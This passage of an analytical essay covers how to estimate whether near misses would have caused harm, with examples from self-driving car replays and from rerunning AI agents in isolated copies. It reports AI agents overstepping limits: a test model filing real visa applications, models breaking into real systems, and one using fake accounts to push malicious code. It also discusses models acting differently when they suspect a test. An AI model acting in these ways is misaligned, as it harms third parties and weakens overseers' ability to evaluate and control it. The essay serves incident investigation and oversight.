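An example with 100 events shows where the range comes from. With the safeguard, 10 end in harm and 90 do not, and the near miss is one of the 90. Without it, 30 of the same 100 events would end in harm. The probability that the near miss would have caused harm is the share of the 90 that are among those 30. If the 10 events that end in harm with the safeguard would also do so without it, the other 20 of the 30 are among the 90, which gives 22%. If the safeguard itself causes the harm in those 10 events, and they would have ended well without it, all 30 are among the 90, which gives 33%.

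With more data of the same kind, we could estimate the 30% and the 10% more precisely, but Holland's fundamental problem would still prevent us from learning how the two groups overlap. Tian and Pearl proved that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

One such assumption is that the safeguard never causes harm, which makes the answer exactly 22%. This is questionable for AI agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may find a more dangerous way around it. In the visa case, the model went to the real website only after it could no longer use the practice page, which shows the mechanism even though the practice form was not a safeguard. Cross attributes this behavior to persistence, which also makes agents useful.

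A trial can partly test the assumption that the safeguard never causes harm. If harm is more common in ordinary operation, with the safeguard sometimes on, than in a trial with it always off, then the safeguard must be causing some of the harm. A safeguard that passes this test may still cause harm occasionally.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that even incomplete knowledge of which factors influence which can also tighten the bounds. For example, a developer may know that the filter can affect customers only by blocking traffic.

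In practice the overlap is often a minor problem. The range is *q*/(1 − *q*) wide, which depends only on how often harm occurs despite the safeguard. If this happens in 1% of events, the range is about one percentage point wide. If it never happens, the two bounds are equal and PS is *p*.

The assumption that the developer assigned the safeguard independently of risk is a bigger worry, because developers tend to put safeguards where they expect trouble. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption, operating records alone are compatible with any PS from 0 to 100%. The results of a randomised trial alone are also compatible with any PS in that range, but combining them with operating records can produce informative bounds.

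Their invented example concerns a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of patients who take it die, compared with 1.4% of those who don't. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, the figures are 0.2% and 2.8%. Mr B, who survived without taking the drug, wants to know how likely he would be to die if he took it. The data show only that the answer lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. He can't simply use the 1.6% or the 0.2%, because his decision to avoid the drug and his survival are both evidence about him. A near miss is much like Mr B's case, since the developer chose to protect that event and it ended well.

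### How likely is "would"?

If the harm rate is 30% without the safeguard and 10% with it, the probability of necessity is at least 67%. If the safeguard had been off and harm had followed, a court could reasonably find that the missing safeguard was probably to blame. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk, and here the risk tripled. But if the safeguard was on and no harm followed, a developer can just as correctly say that the event would probably have been harmless without the safeguard.

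"More likely than not" is therefore a poor threshold for reporting near misses. It suits a court assigning blame for harm that has happened, but a regulator would surely want to hear about an event that had a one-in-five chance of killing someone. The event in this example would meet a 10% threshold but not a 50% one. A 25% threshold falls inside the range, so the rule would also have to specify which end counts. The upper end seems better for a reporting duty, because an unnecessary report usually does less harm than a missed warning.

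The result also depends on what counts as one event. If each of the 20 visa applications had an independent 5% chance of causing some harm, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. The true figure would probably be lower, since the same model filed all of the applications on the same website. But a developer that assessed each application separately against a 10% threshold would report none of them.

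### Backup barriers

Suppose a second filter behind the first would also have blocked the upload. The files would have leaked if both filters were removed, but not if only one was. Judged one at a time, then, neither filter made a difference. A company with many layers of protection could use this reasoning to call every event harmless until all the layers fail together. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that their probabilities are too crude for cases with several stages, where the analysis has to include the steps between cause and effect.

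The answer also depends on how we imagine the barrier failing. If somebody had switched off the first filter by mistake, the second would probably have worked, but if the first had failed because the website was missing from a list of forbidden sites that both filters used, the second would have failed too. If the chance of harm with neither filter is 30%, and the second filter stops nine out of ten uploads that reach it, then the chance of harm with only the second filter is 3%, provided that whatever made the first filter fail doesn't affect the second.

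Theories of harm face the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens et al., 2022) discusses an officer who could swim out to save a drowning soldier but doesn't, and the soldier dies. If the officer had rescued him, a gunman would have shot the soldier. Richens and colleagues conclude that the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died anyway.

They contrast this with an account by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, which lets an analyst hold other parts of the situation as they actually were. The gunman did not fire, so the analyst can keep him from firing in the imagined rescue too. The soldier then survives, so the officer counts as having harmed him. Richens and colleagues object that the officer merely failed to benefit the soldier.

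Like the gunman, a backup filter did nothing on the day but would have acted if events had gone differently. The upload looks harmless if the analyst counts what the filter would have done, and dangerous if not. Counting it gives the better estimate of whether harm would have occurred, provided there is evidence that the backup was switched on and working. But the developer should also report how many barriers were left, because an event that only one more filter would have stopped deserves more attention than one with five barriers left. Europe's aviation risk scheme also takes remaining barriers into account.

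### Harm compared with what?

Harm is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid calling this harm by comparing what someone did with a default action, such as keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues instead count an outcome as harm only if it falls below a default level of well-being. Their critics point out that the verdict then depends on where that level is set. In the soldier's case, the level has to be better than death, or shooting him would not count as harming him.

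Whether an AI failure counts as a near miss can depend on the baseline. Imagine an AI tool that checks hospital scans and misses a tumour, which a doctor then finds. If the doctor had missed it too, the patient would have gone untreated. The tool would then have done no harm compared with having no tool, but a great deal compared with a tool that works as its maker promised. Neither theory settles which comparison is right, because both require somebody to choose the default. The promised performance seems the fairer baseline here, since the hospital may have given doctors less time per scan because it trusted the tool.

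### A model question

A question about the visa applications that makes all of these choices explicit might read as follows. The 90 days and the 10% are only examples, and the figures in a real rule would need their own justification.

> In May and August 2026, a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. Suppose the applications had been complete, but everything else up to the moment of filing, including the model, its instructions and its web access, had been the same. Assume that the department's staff would have followed their normal procedures, that the usual fee and interview requirements would have applied, and that Anthropic would have found and reported the applications when it did. Compared with the model filing nothing, what is the chance that, within 90 days of filing, at least one application would have taken up an official's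 time, delayed a genuine applicant or led to a visa? The answer should be a range, with evidence for each end. If the upper end is 10% or more, all 20 applications should be reported as one event. The answer should also list separately the barriers to a visa that would still have been in place, with evidence that each was working.

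## Replaying vehicle events in simulation

Companies that test self-driving cars have been making counterfactual judgements for longer than most other AI developers. They put trained drivers behind the wheel to take over when something looked wrong, and after each takeover the company could ask what the car would have done otherwise. This is among the easiest counterfactual questions to answer, because the barrier to remove is clearly the driver's takeover, the car has recorded the seconds before it, and a vehicle can travel only a limited distance in the few seconds that matter. A replay, which is a simulation of a recorded event with one feature changed, should be more reliable here than for an AI agent with internet access.

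### Google's 13 collisions

A disengagement occurs when the test driver or the system switches off a car's automated driving. California used to require companies with test permits to report their disengagements once a year. The state's definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only cases in which the technology failed or safety required someone to take control, so taking over to park for lunch didn't count.

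Google's 2015 report covered 424,331 miles on public roads. It listed 272 disengagements in which the car detected a failure and 69 in which the test driver took over for safety. In Google's simulations, 13 of the 69 ended in a collision, called a simulated contact, when the driver did not take over. Google attributed 10 of the 13 to its own car.

Fortune (2016) counted 17 accidents involving Google's cars, none of them Google's fault. That count leaves out the ten crashes that the software would apparently have caused if test drivers had not intervened.

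The regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), could do little to check this. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the old rules required a yearly summary of how many miles the cars drove themselves, and when and why they had to disengage. Companies did not have to submit recordings, driving software or a simulator. The DMV could see that Google reported 13 simulated contacts, but it could not find out whether a different simulator would have produced five or 30, or whether Google had judged the other 56 takeovers correctly. Google volunteered ten of its own mistakes, which suggests it reported in good faith, but its simulator could still have been inaccurate.

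### Waymo's method

Google's project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its researchers explained their method in much more detail in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with test drivers, and 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

The replay begins at the takeover. The analysts give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds in simulation. They use the version that was running on the car that day, because Waymo's engineers used the 2019 disengagements to improve later versions, whose results on the same events would look better than they should.

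The analysts then check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user, assuming that everyone else moved exactly as they did in reality. An overlap doesn't prove that they would have collided, because the others were responding to the test driver. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind drives through it, because that vehicle had no reason to brake in reality.

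Where there is an overlap, the analysts replace the other road user's recorded path with one generated by a behaviour model. The model predicts how soon a person would react to something unexpected and how hard they would then brake or swerve. Waymo calibrated its models on data from real collisions and near-collisions, and it uses different ones for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If the two paths still meet, the event is a simulated contact.

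Finally, the analysts grade the severity of each contact based on what the car hits, how fast and at what angle. The standard scale they use runs from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (critical injuries possible). S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and the replays predicted contact after another 27 disengagements. In two of the actual contacts, the driver had already taken over, and the replay predicted a somewhat worse crash without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. All were S0 or S1, although the worst, a simulated crash with a car that turned left across the Waymo car's path, came close to S2. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact.

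Some of the verdicts depended on how the analysts assumed another driver would behave. Late one night, a car came towards a Waymo in the wrong lane, and the test driver took over. In the simulated replay, the Waymo braked to a halt and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The analysts had assumed that the other driver would not swerve, because the way they were driving suggested that they were badly impaired or tired. The assumption was reasonable, but it counted against Waymo, because an alert driver in the simulation might have avoided the collision.

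The method is more lenient in other cases, because the analysts use the behaviour models only after they find an overlap. The models can therefore rule out a predicted collision but can't reveal one that the replay missed. For example, a cyclist might stop because the test driver swerved towards him. In the replay the Waymo does not swerve, but the cyclist still follows his recorded path and stops. The analysts find no overlap and look no further, although without the swerve he might have ridden into the car's path.

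Even a low rate of such errors would matter. If the 27 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of the disengagements, there must have been more than 27,000 in total. A simulator that wrongly cleared one in every thousand would have missed about as many contacts as it found. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that another driver might have avoided a predicted collision, or been distracted at the critical moment and caused one that the replay did not predict. They also leave out secondary collisions, such as those that follow when a car bounces into the next lane. This omission probably matters less, because in 99% of comparable police-reported crashes there was no second impact or it was no worse than the first.

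These results describe 2019 software and are now mainly of historical interest. Waymo has since moved to a commercial service without test drivers, so there are no takeovers to replay. Its cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. In its public safety data, Waymo now mostly compares the actual crash rates of its driverless cars with estimates for human drivers. Its counterfactual claims about single events therefore tend to be about what a human driver would have done in the car's place.

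### How a reaction time can settle the verdict

Waymo's 2020 results came from models that always give the same response to the same situation. Schwall and colleagues chose them for "transparency and simplicity", and say that modeling a range of possible responses would be more complex but potentially better.

Two cars travel at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 18 metres apart. The one in front brakes, and the one behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of *t* seconds. Once both are braking, they need the same distance to stop. The only difference is the distance that the follower covers before it starts to brake, which is 15*t* metres. They touch if this is more than the gap:

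15*t* > 18, or *t* > 1.2 seconds

A model that fixes the reaction time at 1.0 second predicts no contact, and the company records a harmless event. With the same recording and the same physics, a model with a reaction time of 1.3 seconds predicts a collision. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the follower is still moving at about 4 metres per second when it hits the car in front.

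Now suppose that drivers' reaction times follow a bell curve with an average of 1.0 second and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. About 25% of drivers would need more than 1.2 seconds, so the chance of contact is about 25%. Over ten such events, the fixed model predicts no collisions, while the model with varying reaction times predicts two or three. The fixed model can also overestimate the risk. If the gap were 14 metres, it would predict a collision every time, but only about 59% of drivers would react too slowly to avoid one.

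A reporting threshold of 10%, like the one in the model question about the visa forms, would require a report of the first event. A developer with a fixed model could not apply that threshold, because its model outputs only yes or no.

The spread should also reflect what the recording shows about this driver, which is the first of Pearl's three steps. The chance of contact would be lower than 25% if the follower had reacted quickly to an earlier slowdown, and much higher if a camera had shown them looking at a phone. Waymo's analysts did something like this by hand when they decided that the wrong-way driver was impaired.

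### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car that was queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She ran into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it, and a driverless Waymo hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles.

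Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presented the crash as evidence for its technology. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph, when the car would have had more than five times as much energy. If Waymo is right, the event was partly a near miss, because the software prevented a worse injury.

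Waymo didn't say which model it used or link to a paper. The most likely candidate is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which Waymo researchers published in 2022. It represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. The 2020 paper also mentions a model for someone who emerges from behind an obstruction. Even with the right paper, a reader could not reproduce the 14 mph figure without the car's recording and Waymo's settings.

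Rough arithmetic shows how the claim depends on the human's assumed reaction time. If both drivers brake hard, at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.6 seconds and slowing from 17 to 14 mph about 0.2 seconds. Because the imaginary human brakes later and so reaches the point of impact sooner, the human must have started to brake about a quarter of a second after the car did. That delay is plausible for a person. If the model is wrong about the human's reaction by a tenth of a second, the 14 mph becomes roughly 12 or 16 mph, which is still faster than the software's 6 mph.

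The assumption about speed matters more. The phrase "in this same situation" implies that the human driver is going 17 mph when the girl appears. The notice opening the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's investigation (NHTSA, 2026) lists several reasons a careful driver might already have been going more slowly: it was drop-off time, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and several vehicles were double-parked.

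Suppose the human has the same reaction time and brakes as before and is the same distance away when the girl appears, but is travelling at a different speed. At 15 mph, the human would hit her at about 11 mph, and at 12 mph, at about 2 mph. At 25 mph, the human would hardly have slowed before hitting her. These figures are the same however hard both drivers brake, as long as they brake equally hard, but they don't account for how far the girl would have moved in the extra time.

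Waymo's car could therefore have reacted faster than a person would, as the company says, and still have done more harm than a careful person would have, as its critics say. Choosing which human driver to compare it with means choosing a baseline, like the default in the theories of harm. The speed limit doesn't settle the dispute either. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. A car going 17 mph covers that distance in less than two seconds, and the preliminary account doesn't give the Waymo car's speed inside the slower zone.

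People mostly argued about whether the crash was reassuring. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* describes critics who saw a dangerous experiment on public streets and defenders who saw proof that the car was safer than a human driver. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the crash was the second time in federal records that a Waymo had made contact with a child. Schools were already worried for other reasons. Education Week (2026) reports that one district had urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

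Federal investigators at the NTSB are better placed than the public to test Waymo's claim. They have video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car, so they don't depend entirely on the company's records. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact, and when it appeared in March, the board had not yet determined the probable cause. The board may never rule on the 14 mph figure, because it can explain the crash without deciding how a hypothetical driver would have fared.

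### Why disengagement counts mislead

Since few outsiders could examine a replay, journalists and investors often compared companies by miles driven per disengagement. In 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements in California. Waymo had 124, although it drove 635,868 miles, more than 95% of the total. Waymo therefore averaged about one disengagement every 5,100 miles, while the other eight companies together averaged at least one every 14 miles.

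Waymo's technology was probably better, but that doesn't mean it was several hundred times safer. A company that tests on quiet, familiar roads will have fewer disengagements than one that looks for difficult junctions. Telling drivers to take over at the first doubt, rather than wait, raises the count but makes testing safer. Treating a low count as a sign of safety therefore gives companies a reason to have their drivers wait longer.

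Fenwick, a law firm, also argued in 2020, in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, that the metric rewarded companies for testing in easier conditions, and for testing on real roads even when simulation might teach them more. It added that California gave little guidance on how to describe a disengagement, so two companies could use different words for the same problem.

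Counts from a single company may not be comparable either. The 2020 Waymo paper counts every switch out of automated driving, whatever the reason. Its results imply at least 27,000 disengagements, or one every 226 miles, compared with one every 5,100 miles in the California report for 2016. The years and places differ, but Waymo's cars had surely not become 20 times worse, so much of the difference must come from how disengagements are defined.

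Replays were meant to help with this problem by separating the takeovers that mattered from those that did not. If a company counts only the takeovers that lead to contact in simulation, it relies on its modellers' judgement instead of its drivers', and the modellers' judgement is even harder for an outsider to examine.

### What California and the federal government now require

California dropped disengagement reports in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. The state's DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because drivers often take over for routine or precautionary reasons. The industry had asked for the change.

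Companies that test with a driver must instead file monthly reports of every time the driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's rules require this "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how the event would have ended. A company can no longer omit an event on the grounds that a replay showed no contact.

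The company still has to decide what counts as a system failure. Suppose the software is working normally but misjudges a gap in traffic, and the test driver brakes. The old rule clearly covered this, because safety required the driver to take over. Under the new rule, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Some of Google's 69 safety disengagements, perhaps including some of the 13 simulated contacts, might not be reportable today. The DMV has removed a lot of noise from the data, but it may also have removed some of the most useful near misses.

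The new rules on hard braking leave less to interpretation. A company with a testing permit must report any braking by the automated system that cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A computer can find these events in the logs without anyone having to imagine what would have happened otherwise, but the criteria don't include how close the car came to hitting anything.

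The braking rule also excludes streets like the one where the girl was hurt, which had a speed limit of 25 mph. If the Waymo had stopped an inch short of her, there would have been no crash to report. The braking rule would not have applied either, both because of the speed limit and because Waymo's passenger service runs under a deployment permit. The California State Assembly says the rule covers only vehicles with a testing permit. The DMV could still have asked about the event, but only if it had learned of it from someone else.

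NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal rule dating from 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use, but it does not cover near misses. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for the most urgent reports from one day to five (Mayer Brown, 2025). Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the same day and filed the required report five days later. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025). NHTSA also warns that companies have sometimes gotten basic facts wrong, describing a driver-assistance system as a fully automated one or the reverse.

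California now requires the same crash reports from every permit holder, and will keep requiring them even if the federal government repeals its order. It can also reduce a company's fleet or limit where and when its cars drive, whereas under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

### What an outsider would need to repeat a replay

Regulators have reason to want the raw data and not just a company's account of it, because a company that can mislead them about what happened can more easily mislead them about what would have happened. In October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video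 of the crash before the dragging began.

To repeat one of Waymo's 2020 replays, an outsider would need:

- the car's position, motion and sensor data up to the takeover, and the movements of everyone nearby for several seconds afterwards;
- the software version that was running on the car, and a simulator that can run it;
- the behaviour models, with their reaction times, their braking limits and the data that Waymo used to calibrate them;
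- a note of every assumption that an analyst made by hand, such as the decision that the wrong-way driver was impaired;
- the rules for grading severity.

This would be enough to check one verdict. To check the claim that more than 99.9% of disengagements were harmless, the outsider would also need a random sample of the events that Waymo cleared. To find out whether the simulator can be trusted, they would want replays of ordinary drives in which nobody took over, so that they could compare the predicted movements with the real ones. This test is useful but limited because, as Laudy notes, a simulator that predicts uneventful driving well may still be wrong about the moments before a crash.

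California can now obtain part of the first item. Companies must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and keep it for three years, and the DMV may ask for similar data about a system failure. But the storage rule applies only to collisions, so the recording of a near miss may be gone before anyone asks for it. The rules' examples of data also stop at the moment of the event, but a replay requires data on what other people did next. The DMV can ask for more, but the rules don't mention the driving software or the behaviour models. Companies may also black out trade secrets in the version the public can request.

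Companies have good reasons not to hand over their driving software. A regulator's engineers could instead run the replays on a company's computers, choosing the events and changing the assumptions themselves. They would still have to trust that the company had given them the right version of the software, but they could see how easily the verdict changes when the assumptions do.

An easier measure would help even people who can't inspect a company's work on site. With each verdict, the company could publish the value of the main assumption at which the verdict would change. In the example of the two cars, that value is a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, which anyone can compare with published studies of human drivers. For Santa Monica, on the rough assumptions above, it is a speed of about 13 mph. A driver who had slowed to less than that before the girl appeared would have hit her at a lower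 speed than Waymo's car did, or not at all.

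## Rerunning an AI agent from its logs

A vehicle replay covers a few seconds of driving, but an AI agent may work for hours before a barrier stops it, exchanging text with websites, databases and other agents. Almost everything the agent does after that may depend on the barrier. The nearest equivalent to a replay is a rerun, in which investigators restore the agent to a saved point in its record and let it continue from there, usually many times.

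They could instead read the record and judge what the agent would have done next, but reading is less reliable than it seems. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that had failed to fix software bugs. Four AI models read the transcripts and marked the step where they thought each agent first went wrong. The researchers then restarted the agents many times from just before and just after the marked steps. For 66% of the marked steps, the agent was no less likely to succeed after the step than before it. A person with a software background did little better, with no drop at five of the ten marked steps tested.

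In July 2026, Anthropic relied on what Claude models had written about their beliefs to explain why they had broken into real systems during security tests. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company revised this explanation in September after further tests, which included regenerating parts of the transcripts. It regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed", and its new diagnosis included recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

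### What developers have to save

To rerun the blocked upload of customer files, investigators would need at least the following.

| Record | Why the rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and the software around it | Another version might never attempt the upload |
| All prompts, including the developer's standing instructions | A small change in wording can change what the agent tries |
| Tool calls (the commands it sent to other programs) and the replies | The agent chose each step in the light of earlier replies |
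| Permissions and accounts | These limit which files it could have leaked |
| Random settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words | A lower temperature makes unusual actions rarer |
| State of outside systems | The website may have changed its upload rules since |

Investigators also need some idea of why the agent attempted the upload, or they may leave the cause out of their copy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice or understand something, choose well or carry out a plan properly.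 If a malicious page prompted the upload and the investigators' copy contains only a clean version of that page, the agent may do nothing wrong in the rerun, which would make the near miss look harmless.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what reports of attacks on agents should contain. They separate what the design allowed from what the agent did, so a report would list both the tools the agent could have used and those it used. A rerun needs both lists because, without the barrier, the agent may use a tool it didn't use in the real run. The report would also record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and which person or agent gave it the task.

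Much of this evidence may disappear early. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can have nothing stored. Anthropic found the visa application from May 2026 about four months after its model filed it, so a 30-day limit on internal test records would have erased the evidence. The EU AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack may go unnoticed for longer than that. The act also doesn't specify that logs must include tool calls or changes to memory.

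### From the saved record to a count

Investigators first rebuild the agent's surroundings in an isolated copy, so that nothing it does can reach a real customer. Shen and colleagues started a fresh virtual computer for each run and reran the agent's recorded commands in order. After each command they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring trivial differences such as timestamps, and they discarded the run at the first mismatch. They rebuilt 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 had produced values that change every time. Researchers can replace a run they can't rebuild, but someone investigating a particular near miss has no substitute, so losing about a quarter of all events would be a serious problem.

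The next step is to remove only the named barrier, here the network filter. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), researchers made a similarly narrow change by re-executing an agent's recorded steps up to a chosen point, inserting one message and letting the agent finish. This let them observe the message's effect instead of inferring it. Investigators should also do some reruns with the filter on. If harm follows in some of those too, the filter was weaker than it looked in the original run.

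The agent then continues many times from the same point. In the method of Shen and colleagues, it receives only the recorded messages and can take only as many steps as remained in its original budget. Each continuation uses a new random seed, the number that determines its random choices, so the agent can act differently each time.

Finally, investigators count the harmful endings, using a rule they wrote down before the first rerun. They could use the rule in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a study of what agents do after one of their commands fails, which counts an action as harmful if it changes something in a way the task did not allow. The researchers saved the database before the failure, after it and at the end. They recorded separately whether the agent took a harmful action and whether a violation remained at the end. An agent that publishes customer files and deletes them two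 minutes later has taken a harmful action but may not have left a violation, so a rule for near misses has to specify which one counts. Even a clear rule leaves some doubtful cases. In a sample of 200 episodes, the study's labels agreed on whether there was a harmful action in only 169.

### How many reruns are enough

If no rerun ends in harm, the true rate of harm may still be well above zero. Suppose the rate is *r* and the reruns are independent. The chance that *n* reruns all end harmlessly is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

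*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 reruns this gives 4.9%. A developer that sees no harm in 60 reruns can say that the rate is probably below about 5%, but not that the event was harmless. Dividing three by the number of reruns gives a quick approximation. It takes 29 harmless reruns to rule out a rate of 10%, the threshold in the model question about the visa forms, and 299 to rule out 1%.

The margin of error is wider when a few reruns end in harm. If 3 of 60 do, the best estimate of the rate of harm is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%. If a 10% threshold applies to the upper end of that range, the developer would have to report the event or do more reruns.

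The number of reruns should be fixed in advance, like the rule for counting. An agent that causes harm 10% of the time has a 35% chance of causing none in ten reruns, so a developer that keeps running sets of ten until one shows no harm will soon get such a set. More reruns also can't correct an error they all share, such as a copied website that rejects uploads the real one would have accepted.

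A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why a single rerun is weak evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, and the model went beyond the exercise's limits in nine runs. At that rate, anyone who ran it once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even with 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11% to 35%.

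### Why a rate doesn't settle the real event

Because of the fundamental problem that Holland described, even an accurate rate can't show whether the one real run would have ended in harm.

Saving the random seed does not solve this. It lets investigators reuse the random numbers from the original run, but once the barrier is gone, the agent faces choices it never faced in reality, and the old numbers have no fixed meaning for them. Suppose that after a successful upload the agent has a 70% chance of leaving the files online and a 30% chance of deleting them, and that the next random number between 0 and 1 is 0.8. If the software assigns the numbers up to 0.7 to leaving the files and the rest to deleting them, the agent deletes them. If it assigns the numbers up to 0.3 to deleting the files and the rest to leaving them, the files stay online. Both versions would produce the same rates over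 many reruns. The developer's software uses one particular order, so the question may have an answer, but the answer depends on a programming convention unrelated to how dangerous the agent was.

A reporting rule should therefore require the rate of harm across reruns from the saved point, rather than a verdict on the single run. The two differ little when the rate is close to 0 or 100%, which seems to be common. Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 coding tasks with the same settings. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, failed every time on 28, and had mixed results on the other 45, almost a third. The true share of tasks where results can vary is probably higher, because an agent that succeeds eight times out of eight could still have a failure rate of up to 31%.

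Rerunning an agent from a saved point near the end of a run may still produce different outcomes. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), researchers kept the record of simulated medical consultations and had each AI agent repeat only its final diagnosis, 2,000 times per agent. The evidence the agent had already gathered mostly, but not entirely, determined whether the diagnosis was right. In a substantial minority of consultations, weaker agents were right roughly half the time.

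### Websites, people and suspicious models

Shen and colleagues could rebuild most of their runs because the agents worked on software inside a virtual computer with no network connection. An agent that uses the internet depends on systems that its developer doesn't own and can't copy, and letting the rerun use the real systems would be reckless. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the nine runs affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access in such tests.

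Investigators therefore have to build an imitation website, and the result of the rerun depends on how it behaves, so they should build more than one version. If the files leak in 40% of reruns when the imitation accepts uploads from strangers, and in none when it rejects them, the main uncertainty is whether the real website accepts such uploads. The investigators should ask its owner.

People are harder to imitate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of the AISI runs, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Investigators can rerun the model, but they can't show the same person the same messages again without hindsight. They can still estimate separately how often the model would send a convincing request and how often a developer would approve it. Suppose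 the model sends one in 40% of reruns, and other evidence suggests that between 5% and 50% of developers would approve it. The chance of harm is then between 2% and 20%. This range includes the 10% threshold, and more reruns would hardly narrow it because most of the uncertainty is about how developers would respond.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness. An isolated copy with an imitation website gives the model many clues. Specialists disagree about the size of the effect. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

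If a model suspects a test, the bias could go either way. It may behave well because it expects someone to be checking, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in the incidents the company rediagnosed, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was real.

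The developer can partly check the copy by restarting the agent from a point before it attempted the upload, with the filter still on. If the agent doesn't attempt the upload in any of 60 reruns, then either the real attempt had less than about a 5% chance of happening, or the copy differs from reality in a way that affects the agent. The developer should rule out the second explanation before relying on any reruns with the filter off.

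### METR's six days at OpenAI

Outsiders had an unusual chance to examine such records after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August.

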